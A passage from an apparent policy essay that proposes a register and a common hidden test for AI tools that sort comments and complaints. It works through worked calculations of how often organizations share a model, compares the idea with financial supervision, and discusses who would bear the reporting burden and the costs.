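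| Notice of changes | Incident reports, though these come afterwards | Advance warning, with test results for the old and new versions |

A list of companies wouldn't be enough, because shared errors can come from the model or from the product built on it.

From the register, a regulator could calculate how often people would encounter the same model twice. Suppose it lists 1,000 deployments. Model A has 400, B has 250, C has 150, and 20 other models have ten each. If someone writes to two of the organizations at random, the chance that both use the same model is the sum of the squared shares:

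0.4² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 20 × 0.01² ≈ 0.25.

For three organizations, the sum of the cubed shares is about 0.08. The combined share of the top three suppliers, such as the Bank's figure, isn't enough to calculate how often organizations would share a supplier. If the top three split 44% equally and 56 others had 1% each, two random deployments would share a supplier about 7% of the time. If one of the three had 42% and the other two had 1% each, they would share one about 18% of the time.

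These numbers measure exposure to a common model, but the regulator would need the common test to measure how often the model makes mistakes. Suppose the regulator hides 200 rare complaints among ordinary comments and runs the set through the five most widely used products, and each product's report omits 60 of the complaints. If the omissions were independent, an average of about 0.5 complaints would be missing from all five reports (200 × 0.3⁵). If 25 were missing from all five, the regulator could give those 25, mixed in with the rest of the set, to several human teams. If the teams also omitted them, the complaints may be hard to recognize or too minor to report. If the teams included most of them, the products probably share a weakness.

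The regulator would have to keep some of the comments secret and replace them regularly, or suppliers could adjust their products to pass. The test would also work only for concerns that somebody had thought to include, so a regulator that had never heard of painful hands and time limits would leave them out.

The test would also change what counts as a replaceable supplier. A bank that can quickly switch cloud companies has some protection against an outage, but a ministry that can quickly switch models is protected against a misreading only if the new model makes different mistakes. Language models from different developers share many errors, so a ministry could have little real choice even if the register lists a dozen competing suppliers.

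Notice of model changes would help people interpret trends. Suppose that in October, 12 of 20 employers report a sharp rise in complaints about pay. If the register shows that only those 12 received a new model version in September, the software is the likely cause. Each supplier could run the common test on both versions before switching and publish how much each topic's count changed. Viva Glint's customers, who learned of one model change two months late, would have had that information in time.

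### Why finance is an easier case

In July 2024, a flawed update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and interrupted banking and payment services, and customers noticed. Financial firms report serious technology failures under DORA, and outside suppliers caused a third of the failures in the first annual count (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Nobody could compile such a count for misfiled comments, because an organization that misfiles a complaint sees no outage or loss, only one more comment under "technical problems" on a chart.

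The difference is smaller for AI than for computer crashes, though. The Bank of England warns that AI's effects may not show up promptly in market data or measures of firms' resilience, because firms use it inside many internal processes. A bank that wrongly turns down a good borrower never learns that the borrower would have repaid. But bad loans eventually produce losses, which supervisors can use as a starting point.

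Financial supervisors also have a mandate to address systemic risk, which EU law defines in finance as disruption that could seriously harm the internal market and the wider economy. Hacker and colleagues cite research that contrasts finance's fairly explicit mandates and indicators with the vaguer ones in digital regulation. No authority has the job of finding concerns that institutions have failed to hear. Equality and data protection regulators would not normally look for a minor point about pensions that was left out of five reports. A new duty to find such concerns would need a limit, because institutions are entitled to hear a concern and decide that it doesn't matter. A regulator that graded their lists of themes would be interfering in that decision.

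In one respect, software that reads comments is easier to supervise than markets are. To learn how traders would behave in a crisis, the Bank has to invent one and ask firms what they would do, but the firms may act differently in a real crisis. The software will process test comments much as it processes real ones, provided the settings are the same. Testing it would be fairly cheap once someone had the authority to require the tests.

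### Who would fill in the forms

Unlike banks, a village council or a shop with three staff doesn't employ people to deal with supervisors, and it may not know which model its software uses. Wraight reports that even among financial firms, only 24% of respondents to the Bank's 2026 survey claimed deep knowledge of AI systems from outside suppliers, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves.

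Suppliers should do most of the reporting. The register would take 100,000 hours a year if 100,000 organizations each spent an hour on it, but only 6,000 if 60 suppliers each spent 100 hours reporting for their customers. The suppliers' answers would probably also be more accurate. Organizations that build their own tools from a model have no such supplier, so they would have to report for themselves, perhaps only if they process more than 10,000 comments a year. Exempting small users might lose little information. In the Bank's survey, almost half of firms reported ten AI systems or fewer, while the ten firms with the most accounted for 43% of all systems.

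Someone would still have to pay for the register. British regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical third parties (Financial News, *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026). If suppliers of comment-reading software paid, they would probably pass some of the cost on to customers. Buyers might also treat a listing as a mark of approval and choose the best-known products, which would increase the sharing that the register was meant to measure.

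The benefit is also uncertain, because nobody yet knows how often real tools lose the same comments. This is a reason to run the common test once, on volunteers' products, before requiring anyone to register. A government could also start with its own departments. Britain already asks its departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools, and each department could add the model's exact version and the date of its last change in a few minutes.
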